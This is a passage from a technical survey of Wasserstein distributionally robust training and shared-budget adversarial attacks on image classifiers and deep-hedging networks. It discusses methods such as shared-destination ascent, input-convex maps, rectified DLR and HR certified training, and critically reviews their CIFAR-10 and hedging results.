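| (−3.96, −2.00) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 468.5 | 21.7 | 403.5 |
| (−4.58, −1.98) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 476.4 | 23.7 | 405.5 |

The first row is the result of separate ascent, the second swaps its destinations, and the last is the true optimum.

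The wasted transport, which the paper calls the Monge gap, is the average cost of the map minus the lowest average cost of producing the same new distribution. Here it is about 4.3. Removing the waste leaves the losses unchanged and saves γ per unit of cost, so

shortfall ≥ γ × wasted transport.

In the example, the bound is 3 × 4.3 = 12.9, but the full shortfall is about 147. Most of the shortfall arises because one point climbed the wrong ridge. The crossing is a sign of this error, but the bound includes little of the resulting loss. A map can also be poor without wasting anything, for example if it leaves every point in place.

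A bad attack can stop training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues subtract a constant b from the loss and multiply the result by a parameter θ between 0 and 1. They set b to the average loss that separate ascent reaches. At θ = 1, the gradient computed from that attack is zero, so θ stays at 1. The gradient computed from the best attack is about 163, so a training step would lower θ. They chose b to produce this failure, so the example proves that it can happen but not that it is common.

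### Sharing destinations within a batch

Their first remedy is multi-start particle ascent. It lets each data point in a batch use any destination that another point has found:

1. Start with the clean data points as the list of candidate destinations.
2. For each data point, choose the candidate with the highest net value. Several points may choose the same one.
3. Take several gradient steps uphill from each chosen position. The new positions become the candidates.
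4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, choose once more, and update the model on the result.

In the two-ridge example, the point at (−1, 1) has a loss of 34.3 at its original position. At the other data point its loss would be 85.6, and subtracting the transport cost of 3 × 8 = 24 leaves a net value of 61.6. Because this is higher than 34.3, the climb starts from the other data point and reaches the higher ridge.

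The last choice of candidates guarantees a cyclically monotone result on the batch. The paper also proves that, if the data have a density that is positive everywhere, then for every γ > 0 the shortfall becomes arbitrarily small with high probability as the batch grows, because a large enough batch almost always contains a data point close to each of the best destinations.

That takes an enormous batch in high dimensions. Even for standard Gaussian data, the theorem requires a batch size that grows as (1/tolerance)^(m/2) in m dimensions. For m = 3,072, halving the tolerance multiplies the batch size by 2^1536, or about 10^462. With a realistic batch, sharing can do worse than separate ascent, because a point may jump to a candidate that looks better at first but leads up to a lower peak. Climbing before the first choice would rule this out, but would lose the large-batch guarantee. In the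 paper's experiments, choosing first gave the smaller shortfall.

A regression experiment with a single uncertain quantity helps to separate the two effects of sharing destinations, which are removing waste and providing more starting points. In one dimension, separate ascent is already cyclically monotone, so sharing has no waste to remove. Models trained with shared destinations still had lower loss under shifted data, and this benefit came from having more starting points.

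### Building the rule into a network

Shared destinations exist only for the batch that produced them. The second remedy learns a map for all inputs, as FlowDRO does, but allows only cyclically monotone maps. Rockafellar proved that these are exactly the gradients of convex functions (or subgradients, where the function has a kink). In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the map keeps points in order.

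The learner therefore trains an input-convex neural network, whose output ψ is a convex function of its input, and uses T(x) = ∇ψ(x) as the attack. The network has positive weights between its hidden layers and convex, nondecreasing activation functions, but the weights on direct connections from the input can have either sign. A quadratic term in the last layer lets training start near ψ(x) = ‖x‖²/2, whose gradient leaves every point in place.

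That quadratic term matters more than the rest of the network. It changes the image along a limited number of directions, and raising that number from 32 to 512 in a small network increased the trained classifier's accuracy under PGD from 52.4% to 58.1%. Much larger networks with few directions did no better. In tests with one or two directions, the hidden layers contributed less than a tenth as much as the quadratic term, so the learned attack is close to applying one linear transformation to every image.

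### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then against each adversary for 50 more. The penalised methods all used γ = 30, and pointwise training used a Euclidean limit of 0.5. AutoAttack applied the same limit to every image, so this was again a pointwise test. The corrupted images cover 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity.

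| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% | not given |
| Pointwise | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% | 659 |
| Separate ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.0% | 49.6% | 79.4% | 6,241 |
| WFR sampling | 91.0% | 50.4% | 81.1% | 6,396 |
| Unrestricted network map | 89.5% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 11,051 |
| Shared destinations | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% | 3,612 |
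| Input-convex map | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% | 4,037 |

AutoAttack accuracy was 48.86% for separate ascent, 50.26% for pointwise training, 54.47% for shared destinations and 57.71% for the input-convex map. Lowering γ gradually from 60 to 30 during training raised the input-convex map's accuracy to 58.92%. These gains are much larger than the usual variation between training runs. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), robust accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points across ten copies of one network.

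The two remedies were also the only robust methods to beat ERM on corrupted images, because of their results on the more severe corruptions. On two newly collected sets of similar photographs, ERM still beat every robust method. On the first set, for example, ERM scored 87.1% and the input-convex map scored 82.6%.

The times are hard to interpret because the paper's main text treats them as totals, while its appendix treats them as times per epoch. The main text also describes the input-convex method as faster than every other DRO baseline, although separate ascent took a third of the time.

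Wasted transport probably does not explain the gains on images. Suppose two images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values, which is less than most unrelated photographs differ. Their squared distance is 30.7, so at γ = 30 the transport cost between them is about 920, higher than any realistic cross-entropy. Even if a move raises the loss by 10, the adversary benefits only if the distance is below √(10/30) ≈ 0.58. Each altered image therefore stays far closer to its own original than to any other, so matching altered images to different originals cannot reduce the total transport cost unless the data contain near-duplicates.

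Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a small waste of about 0.0008 for separate ascent, but their estimate is an upper bound. Even taken at face value, it guarantees a shortfall of only 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024. WFR sampling had seven times as much estimated waste and still scored higher under AutoAttack.

Other differences between the methods could have produced the gains. The version with shared destinations took 30 uphill steps of fixed size, while separate ascent took 20 of adaptive size. Some of the adversaries may also have moved the images further during training, because the same transport penalty can lead to different realised budgets.

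The evidence for the geometric argument is better in the pole-balancing task, where the adversary could change only the pole's mass and length. A batch of 64 covers a two-dimensional space well, so the points can make real use of each other's destinations. The table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart left its track, up to 1,000, with γ = 1:

| Training | Unchanged | Heavier pole | Shorter pole | Stronger gravity |
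|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Separate ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| WFR sampling | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Shared destinations | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Input-convex map | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The two remedies also performed best at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, although at 0.1 shared destinations only narrowly beat WFR sampling. The ordinary agent did badly even in the unchanged environment, so some of the improvement comes from better learning in general rather than robustness to new physics.

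### Larger networks and more data

An AutoAttack accuracy of 57.71% is low for this size of attack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 84.86% at almost the same Euclidean limit, 128/255, and 95.54% on clean images. Its network, WideResNet-70-16, was much larger, and its training data included images generated by a diffusion model.

Results for a limit of 8/255 on each pixel roughly indicate how much network size and data contribute. Without generated images, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 50.64% with a ResNet-18 and 57.14% with a WideResNet-70-16, so size added 6.5 points. With 50 million generated images and longer training, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* raised the larger network to 70.69%, another 13.6 points. In April 2026, the leading entry for this limit on RobustBench, a public leaderboard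 based on AutoAttack, was at 73.71%, with an even larger network and 300 million synthetic images.

Size, data and longer training thus account for about 20 points under the pixel limit, and perhaps a similar share of the 27 points under the Euclidean limit. The rest may come from how Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained their networks. The Euclidean limit is easier, since the same large network scores 84.86% under it and 70.69% under the pixel limit. Yet their pointwise ResNet-18 reached only 50.26% under the Euclidean limit, about the same as the earlier ResNet-18 under the pixel limit. A well-trained ResNet-18 should therefore score well above 50.26% under the Euclidean limit, and possibly above 57.71%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for a state-of-the-art training procedure, and they expect their methods to combine with stronger ones. It is more important to test whether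 the gains would survive that combination.

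## From 2023: attacks that spend one budget across the whole data set

Until 2023, researchers trained networks against a distributional adversary and then tested them with pointwise attacks. Zheng, Chen and Ren came closest to a distributional test in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2019). In their method, the change to each image depends on the changes to the others, but each change is still limited to ε. Bai and colleagues let the images share one limit, in what they believed was the first attack of its kind.

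### What the adversary gains from a very small budget

The attack starts from the same linear approximation as Staib and Jegelka's one-step method. Let g_i be the size of the loss's gradient at data point i, measured in the dual norm. If each point moves a short distance r_i in its steepest direction, the average loss rises by about the average of r_i·g_i. By Hölder's inequality, the largest rise within the budget is ε·Υ, where

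Υ = (average of g_i^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The adversary reaches it by moving each point a distance

r_i = ε·(g_i/Υ)^(q−1).

For small ε, the worst-case risk is then approximately the clean risk plus ε·Υ. When p = 2, q is also 2, so Υ is the root-mean-square gradient, as in Gao's approximation. Each point then moves in proportion to its own gradient. When p = ∞, q is 1, so every point moves by ε, as in FGSM.

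Bai and colleagues took the formula from a 2021 theorem by Bartl, Drapeau, Obłój and Wiesel. The theorem covers every distribution in the transport ball, including those that split the mass at a point. For a differentiable loss, it requires a limit on the slope, whereas Sinha and colleagues needed a limit on the curvature.

In the two-point example with a squared loss, the estimate is again 3.0, and the exact worst case is 3.025. The formula gives the correct worst-case moves, 0.1 and 0.3. The estimate is too low only because it does not account for the loss getting steeper as the points move.

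A network's gradient can change direction as well as size, so a single long step may miss the worst case. Bai and colleagues therefore take 50 short steps, each with three parts:

1. Compute the gradient at every image's current position, and Υ over the whole test set.
2. Move each image in its steepest direction, by a distance proportional to (g_i/Υ)^(q−1).
3. Measure how far the images are from their originals, as the p-th root of the average p-th power of distance. If the result exceeds ε, shrink all the changes by the same factor.

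The third part pairs each altered image with its own original, because finding the pairing with the lowest transport cost among 10,000 images takes too long. This can only overstate the transport cost, so the attack never exceeds its budget.

### A loss that ignores images already lost

Cross-entropy is a poor objective for this attack. Once the network misclassifies an image, moving it further raises the cross-entropy but not the error rate, and uses budget that could have gone to another image. This waste does not matter for a pointwise adversary, because it cannot transfer budget between images.

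Bai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a rectified version of a loss from AutoAttack called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it is

−(highest score − second-highest score)/(highest score − third-highest score),

where the scores are the network's outputs for each class. For a misclassified image, it is zero. If the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the 5 belongs to the correct class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It rises to zero as a rival class catches up and then stays flat, so the attack stops pushing. In the original DLR, the loss continues to rise after the mistake.

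They tested the attack on robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table gives average accuracy with a limit of 8/255 on the largest pixel change or 1/2 on the Euclidean change:

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, original DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Order 2, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

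An order-2 adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise one with the same radius, so the true order-2 accuracy cannot be above 57.66% in the first column or 75.78% in the second. Three of the four results without the rectified loss are above these limits, so those attacks were weaker than the order-2 budget allows. Rectifying the loss lowered accuracy by 33.5 points in the first column compared with the original DLR.

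Networks that look equally robust in a pointwise test can differ widely in an order-2 test. Here are two WideResNet-70-16 networks with different additions to their training data:

| Added training data | Clean | Pointwise | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.58% | 47.97% |
| 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% |

A pointwise test counts how many images have an error within ε. It doesn't measure how far each image is from its nearest error, within or beyond ε, which matters to an adversary with a shared budget. Part of the 11-point gap could also come from the attack working better on one network than on the other.

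### Estimating robustness without an attack

Bai and colleagues also used the first-order formula to estimate robust accuracy directly. Let W be the average clean loss on the images that the network misclassifies, V(0) its clean risk and V(ε) its worst-case risk. Their lower bound, up to an error that vanishes faster than ε, is

(robust accuracy)/(clean accuracy) ≥ (W − V(ε))/(W − V(0)).

With W = 2.6, V(0) = 0.6 and V(ε) = 0.8, the right side is 1.8/2 = 0.9, so the network would keep at least 90% of its clean accuracy. Replacing V(ε) with V(0) + ε·Υ makes the estimate fast to compute. For 100 images and a WideResNet-70-16, computing this estimate and a matching upper one took 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack took about 40 minutes.

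The reasoning is that each newly misclassified image raises the average loss by a typical amount, so a small rise in loss means few new errors. But an image close to the decision boundary can cross it with almost no rise in loss. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no permitted attack shifts the correctly classified images, taken as a group, by a distance comparable to ε. That assumption is hard to satisfy, because an attack that moves every image by ε without changing any prediction violates it.

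The formula is therefore safer to use as an estimate than as a guarantee. It tracked the measured accuracy well at small radii, but at a pointwise limit of 8/255 it exceeded some networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, which a valid lower bound cannot do.

### Find the nearest errors, then divide the mass

The rectified loss stops the attack from pushing lost images further, but the attack still moves each image as a whole and doesn't look for the cheapest error. Le and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, split the problem into a search for errors and a division of the budget. Their search treats each correctly classified image separately:

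1. Choose the wrong labels with the highest scores, three of them for CIFAR-10.
2. For each label, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that raises its score fastest relative to the correct label's score.
3. When the network's answer becomes wrong, repeatedly halve the interval between the last right position and the first wrong one, to locate the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest error found for any of the labels.

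A linear programme then decides how much mass to send to each candidate. If w_ij is the mass moved from image i to its candidate j, at distance d_ij, the programme maximises

Σ w_ij × (loss at candidate j),

subject to Σ_j w_ij = 1/N for every image and Σ w_ij·d_ij^p ≤ ε^p. Each image's original position is also a candidate, so any image can stay put. When the loss is classification error and each image has one candidate error, the solution is the knapsack rule, which moves the images nearest an error first. The programme can also choose among several candidates for each image, including the outputs of other attacks.

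The division into two stages matters because any error within ε counts equally in a pointwise attack, so the attack often returns one at the edge of the allowed region even when a nearer one exists. If the network errs at 0.3ε and the attack returns a point at ε, the order-2 cost is 1/0.09 ≈ 11 times what it needs to be. When Le and colleagues used the same halving procedure to shorten the changes from four other attacks, average accuracy at orders 1 and 2 fell by a further 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the attack and data set.

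For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.59% clean accuracy and a radius of 8/255, they found:

| Source of candidate errors | Order 1 | Order 2 | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% |
| Bai and colleagues' attack | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% |
| Le and colleagues' search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% |

All three rows use the linear programme for orders 1 and 2. Without it, Bai and colleagues' attack left 46.71% at order 2. Much of the apparent robustness in the earlier test therefore came from a weak attack. AutoAttack is still the best of the three for the pointwise test, but it took 104 minutes, while the new search took 4.

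The order-2 attack turns 84.59 − 25.19 = 59.4% of the mass into new errors. If it uses its whole budget, this mass travels a root-mean-square distance of ε/√0.594 ≈ 1.3ε, or about 10/255. No image moves further than 16 × ε/4 = 4ε, or 32/255. Changes of that size may be visible as noise, but they usually leave the subject of a picture recognisable, so the attack does not rely on replacing a few photographs with completely different ones. Most of the extra damage comes from images whose nearest error is just beyond the pointwise limit, which the attack reaches with budget saved on images that need only a tiny change.

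Le and colleagues tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At order 2, their search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18, though the other attacks also reached zero on an undefended network. The most robust CIFAR-10 network they tested, a WideResNet-94-16, had an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images, 73.82% under the strongest pointwise attack they ran on it, 42.57% under their search at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1.

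These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better search may find nearer errors. At order 1, the search was not the best on every network. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 it left a robust accuracy of 2.03%, while candidates from Bai and colleagues' attack reduced it to zero. A likely reason is that the search stops at 4ε, and an order-1 adversary can move some points further within its budget.

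### When lower cross-entropy means worse robust accuracy

Choosing the right loss mattered for attacks, and Le and colleagues proved that it also matters for comparing models. Suppose one wants the worst-case risk to rank models in the same order as the worst-case error rate, for every finite data set and every radius. Their first theorem shows that this happens only if the loss is

b_y + a × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right),

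where a is positive and b_y may depend on the label y. In other words, the loss must be classification error itself, up to a change of scale and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy fails because it varies among correct answers according to the model's confidence. The hinge and DLR losses fail too, and so does the rectified DLR, which is flat for wrong answers but not for right ones.

The second theorem shows that, for any positive radius, there are a data set and two models such that the first model has perfect robust accuracy and the second has robust accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. This holds for every order p, including the pointwise case.

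An example with two classes, one data point and p = 2 shows how this happens. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 everywhere. It is never wrong, and its cross-entropy is −ln 0.51 ≈ 0.673 whatever the adversary does. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at one location, 1.026ε from the data point, where it gives 0.499. Moving a unit of mass there costs 1.026²ε² ≈ ε²/0.95, so the adversary can move 95% of it. The results are:

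| Model | Robust accuracy | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.673 |
| B | 5% | 0.660 |

Model A classifies everything correctly, but by a narrow margin. Model B gets 95% of the mass wrong by a narrow margin and the other 5% right with high confidence. Cross-entropy is almost the same for a narrow mistake as for a narrow success, so the ranking depends on B's confidence on that 5%.

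With more classes, the overlap is wider. In a ten-class problem, a model can be right while giving the correct label a probability just above 10%, for a cross-entropy of almost ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and wrong while giving it almost 50%, for a cross-entropy just above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A loss between those two values can come from either a right or a wrong answer.

The theorems prove that cross-entropy can rank some classifiers badly, but not that it usually does so for trained networks. They consider all possible classifiers, including ones that err at a single isolated location, as model B does. A continuous network can only approximate that with a small, steep error region. The first theorem also holds without any adversary, yet ordinary training by cross-entropy produces accurate classifiers.

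A low loss also limits the disagreement, because every error has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. This limit disappears once the worst-case cross-entropy reaches 0.69, and robust image classifiers are close to or beyond that point at the usual radii. For the ResNet-18, the order-1 attack raises the error rate to 87.1%, which implies a worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.60.

Le and colleagues looked for reversals by comparing this ResNet-18 with eight other trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the full test set, they point to one network with both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every order tested. They then used a single test image as the whole data set and produced a complete reversal in all eight pairs, with an error rate of 100% for the network with the lower cross-entropy and 0% for the other. They chose the images to produce reversals, so the second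 test is weak evidence of how often reversals occur.

In practice, this matters more for testing than for training. Researchers can compare finished networks by measuring robust accuracy directly, without ranking them by cross-entropy, but training still needs a smooth loss. Le and colleagues recommend a similar division for attacks, using a smooth loss to guide the search and classification error to allocate the mass.

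### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could defend against order-2 attacks. They took five networks from RobustBench that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained them further, for at most 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. They used a TRADES loss with an order-2 adversary in place of the pointwise one. The adversary used the rectified DLR loss, but the network learned from cross-entropy, because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

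Training works on small batches, whereas the attack needs Υ for the whole data set. They estimated Υ from a random tenth of the training images and gave each batch a radius of

ε × (Υ for the batch)/Υ.

A batch whose root-mean-square gradient is 1.5 times the overall value gets a radius of 1.5ε. If the network stayed fixed, the batches together would use exactly the total budget. Staib and Jegelka stored a budget for every image, which this method does not need to do.

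The best results for each network, with a radius of 8/255 on the largest pixel change, were:

| Original training | Clean accuracy | Pointwise | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Filtered data, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
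| 20 million generated images, modified KL loss | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million generated images, longer training | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks gained between 1 and 10 points of order-2 accuracy but lost some clean accuracy. Pointwise accuracy improved only for the two networks originally trained without extra data. The other three had been trained on far larger collections, and fine-tuning on the 40,000 original images set aside for training may have undone some of what they learned. Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on a loss that includes both adversaries, but they did not try it because of the computation involved.

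The gains depended heavily on the settings. Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network lowered its order-2 accuracy at all four combinations of settings tested. For the network with the modified KL loss, retraining only the last layer worked best, while retraining every layer at the higher learning rate cut its order-2 accuracy from 53.16% to about 19%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under a stronger attack. The study measured order-2 accuracy with a 20-step version of the attack it had trained against. On the original versions of the last two networks, Le and colleagues' attack left accuracies of 35.17% and 34.73%, about 16 and 18 points lower than Bai and colleagues' attack did in the same tests. The fine-tuned networks may lose a similar amount, or more if they learned to resist only one way of searching. The study also reports no control network given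 the same extra training against a pointwise adversary, so extra training of any kind might explain part of the gain for the first two networks, where both kinds of accuracy rose.

### Hedging with too little data

A shared budget makes more sense in finance, where the usual worry is that the whole market model is slightly wrong. A bank that sells an option has to pay its customer if the share price moves a certain way, and it can offset this risk by trading the share in the meantime. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated price paths decides how much of the share to hold on each date. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) treats each path as one data point and lets an adversary alter all the paths within a shared budget.

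Their main example minimises the conditional value-at-risk, here the average loss over the worst fixed share of outcomes. The theory of transport balls requires an ordinary average over paths. The conditional value-at-risk is not one, but it can be found by choosing a single number ω to minimise such an average, so the learner can treat ω as one more parameter of the network.

He and colleagues used the steps of Bai and colleagues' attack and a variant that adjusts the size and the direction of each path's change separately. The variant was stronger, especially at large radii. They first attacked a conventionally trained strategy in the Heston model, in which both the share price and its volatility vary at random. Distance is the largest price change on any date, combined with a weighted equivalent for the variance when the adversary may alter that too:

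| Radius | Loss, price attack | Loss, price and variance attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 7.74 |

At a radius of 0.1 the loss is already 28% higher than without an attack, although the covariances between prices on different dates have changed little. In the last row, the attack on both prices and variance does less damage than the attack on prices alone. The search must have missed a stronger attack, because an adversary who can alter both series could leave the variance alone and do at least as much damage as one who alters only prices.

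The training objective was the loss on the attacked paths plus a multiple of the loss on the original ones. The test set was a million new, unattacked paths from the same model. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss was 2.86 for adversarial training and 6.21 for ordinary training. The worst strategy from any training subset had a loss of 3.60 with adversarial training and 10.62 without. With much more data, both methods' losses fell to about 1.95.

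Here the adversary represents sampling error, which is why the advantage shrinks as the sample grows. The results were similar when He and colleagues changed the model's parameters by up to 10% in either direction, which tests a real shift as well as sampling error. The main comparisons are with ordinary training, so they show a benefit from adversarial training but do not isolate the effect of sharing the budget between paths.

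They also tried real share prices from 9 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic's market turmoil. The strategies had trained on simulated paths from a model fitted to earlier prices, either with fixed parameters or with parameters drawn from a range of past estimates. The table gives profit or loss, with every price path scaled to start at 10:

| Company | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, adversarial | Range, ordinary | Range, adversarial |
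|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −2.261 | −0.579 | −0.830 | −0.739 |
| Amazon | −0.981 | −0.291 | −0.849 | −0.860 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | −2.086 | −0.127 | −0.281 | −0.294 |
| Google | −1.275 | −0.459 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| Microsoft | −4.341 | −0.564 | −0.223 | −0.144 |

With fixed parameters, adversarial training reduced the loss for all five companies, by 87% for Microsoft. When the simulated paths already covered a range of parameters, it helped for three companies and did very slightly worse for the other two. Each figure comes from a single price path, and all five paths cover the same market crisis, so the results are much weaker evidence than five independent tests.

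## From 2023: adversaries that reweight data as well as move it

As adversarial training goes on, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it mostly doesn't happen in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020.

In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) repeated the 2020 experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs, at a pixel limit of 8/255. The network's error on attacked test images was 46.8% at its lowest and 53.9% by the last epoch. The test loss rose even more sharply, because the network grew more confident in its mistakes. Adding a penalty on large weights left the final error at 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the penalty. Stopping training early gave 46.9%.

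Training against a transport ball doesn't prevent robust overfitting. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu and colleagues tested Bui and colleagues' distributional version of PGD training in a similar set-up. Its accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.6% by the end of training, while that of standard PGD training fell from 52.9% to 45.2%. This comparison doesn't cleanly test a shared budget, because Bui and colleagues had found that the weight on their transport penalty dropped to zero during training.

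We should also expect the problem in general, because a radius chosen to match an attacker leaves no margin for sampling error. Covering that error too by moving data alone would require far too large a radius.

Bennouna and colleagues offer a theorem about the gap between training and test loss under attack. They split the average gap into two parts:

1. The gap that ERM would have if the attacked images were its ordinary data.
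2. An extra loss, because the attacker at test time targets the trained model and not the model that the test data would have produced.

The second part is never negative, since an attack aimed at a model does at least as much damage to it as any other permitted attack. But the theorem assumes a Nash equilibrium between learner and adversary, which may not exist for neural networks. It also compares adversarial training with ERM on attacked images, not clean ones, and does not explain why test accuracy falls late in training.

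### One budget for moving and reweighting

An adversary who can also reweight the data can imitate a different kind of sampling error, in which the sample contains too few of the hard cases. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine the two abilities by letting the adversary change the clean distribution P0 in two stages. The adversary first reweights the data points to get an intermediate distribution η, then moves the mass of η to its destinations. With the KL divergence, the total cost of reaching P is

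D(P, P0) = min over η of { KL(η‖P0) + (lowest transport cost from η to P) }.

The learner's problem is then

minimise over θ the maximum, over all P with D(P, P0) ≤ ρ, of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

For a fixed model and n data points, the dual of the inner maximum is

min over γ > 0 of { γρ + γ·log( average over i of exp(φ_γ(z_i)/γ) ) },

where φ_γ is the same penalised loss as before. To see where the formula comes from, fix the price γ. Whatever weight p_i a data point has, its best destination earns φ_γ(z_i) per unit of mass. The adversary then only has to choose the weights that maximise

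Σ p_i·φ_γ(z_i) − γ·Σ p_i·log(n·p_i).

The best weights are proportional to exp(φ_γ(z_i)/γ), and substituting them gives γ times the logarithm in the dual. The Sinkhorn method also has a logarithm of averaged exponentials, but it averages over the possible destinations of one data point rather than over the data points.

Suppose three data points have penalised losses of 1, 2 and 3. Keeping those losses fixed, the weights depend on γ as follows:

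| Price γ | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 3 | Weighted average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 2.13 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 2.85 | 0.66 |

At γ = 1, each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by e ≈ 2.7. At γ = 0.5 it multiplies the weight by 7.4, and the hardest example dominates. (In the full problem a lower γ also makes movement cheaper, so the penalised losses rise too.)

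In the earlier example, with data at 1 and 3, a loss of z²/2, a squared cost and ρ = 0.05, moving the data alone raises the risk from 2.5 to 3.025. Reweighting alone, with a KL budget of 0.05, raises it to about 3.13. An adversary who can do both uses about 0.028 of the budget to shift the weights to 38% and 62%, and the remaining 0.022 to move the points to 1.06 and 3.18, which raises the risk to about 3.34.

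This comparison depends on units, because the formula treats one unit of KL divergence as equal to one unit of squared distance. Birrell and Ebrahimi therefore multiply the transport cost by a tunable scale factor. A very large factor in effect limits the adversary to reweighting data, while a very small one in effect limits it to moving data, provided the budget shrinks with the factor.

With the α-divergences, which the paper also tests, an example gets no weight while its loss is below a threshold. For α = 2, the weight is proportional to how far the loss exceeds the threshold, so a threshold of 1.5 would give the three losses weights of 0, 25% and 75%.

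Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three existing methods and left each method's transport cost unchanged. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the limits that Bui and colleagues had used:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | With reweighting | CIFAR-100 | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional PGD | 48.4% | 48.6% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 49.9% |
| MART | 48.2% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

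All six figures improved, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 3 points. But the TRADES and MART baselines come from Bui and colleagues' paper, whereas the reweighted versions are new runs. When Birrell and Ebrahimi reran distributional PGD on CIFAR-10 with the original code, it scored 48.4%, compared with the 44.8% Bui and colleagues had reported. Rerunning a method can therefore change its score by more than most of the gains in the table. In the row where the baseline was rerun, reweighting added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100.

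### Certified training

In Bennouna and colleagues' holistic robust (HR) training, the adversary can change the data in three ways, each with its own limit. It can move every image freely within a small region, as the pointwise adversary does. It can replace a share α of the training points with anything, to account for points that are completely wrong, for instance because someone has tampered with their labels. It can also reweight the resulting data, subject to a KL divergence of at most r. With α = r = 0, HR training is ordinary adversarial training.

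The KL divergence has its arguments swapped here because of a result about sampling. If a die has true probabilities p, the chance that n rolls show proportions close to q is roughly exp(−n·KL(q‖p)). The set of all p with KL(q‖p) ≤ r therefore excludes the true probabilities with a chance of only about exp(−rn). Similarly, the HR certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−rn + constant), the HR training loss is an upper bound on the test loss under attack, for every model at once and however many parameters the models have.

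The constant hides a difficulty, because images are not like the faces of a die. Each one occurs once, so the proof has to group similar images into cells, and the number of cells matters. Liu and colleagues made this explicit for their own certificate, which needs

r > m·log(4/δ)/n,

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible data. They argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 images have only about 26 effective dimensions. But if those images filled a 26-dimensional cube of side 1, and the learner allowed an extra radius of 8/255 with p = 1, then m would be about 10^39. With 50,000 images, r would have to exceed 10^35, and the experiments use 0.1. The certificate gives a reason for the shape of the set, but no guarantee at the settings that people use.

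In practice, each step of HR training has three parts:

1. Attack every image in the batch with PGD.
2. Solve a small convex problem for the weights that make the batch's loss highest within α and r.
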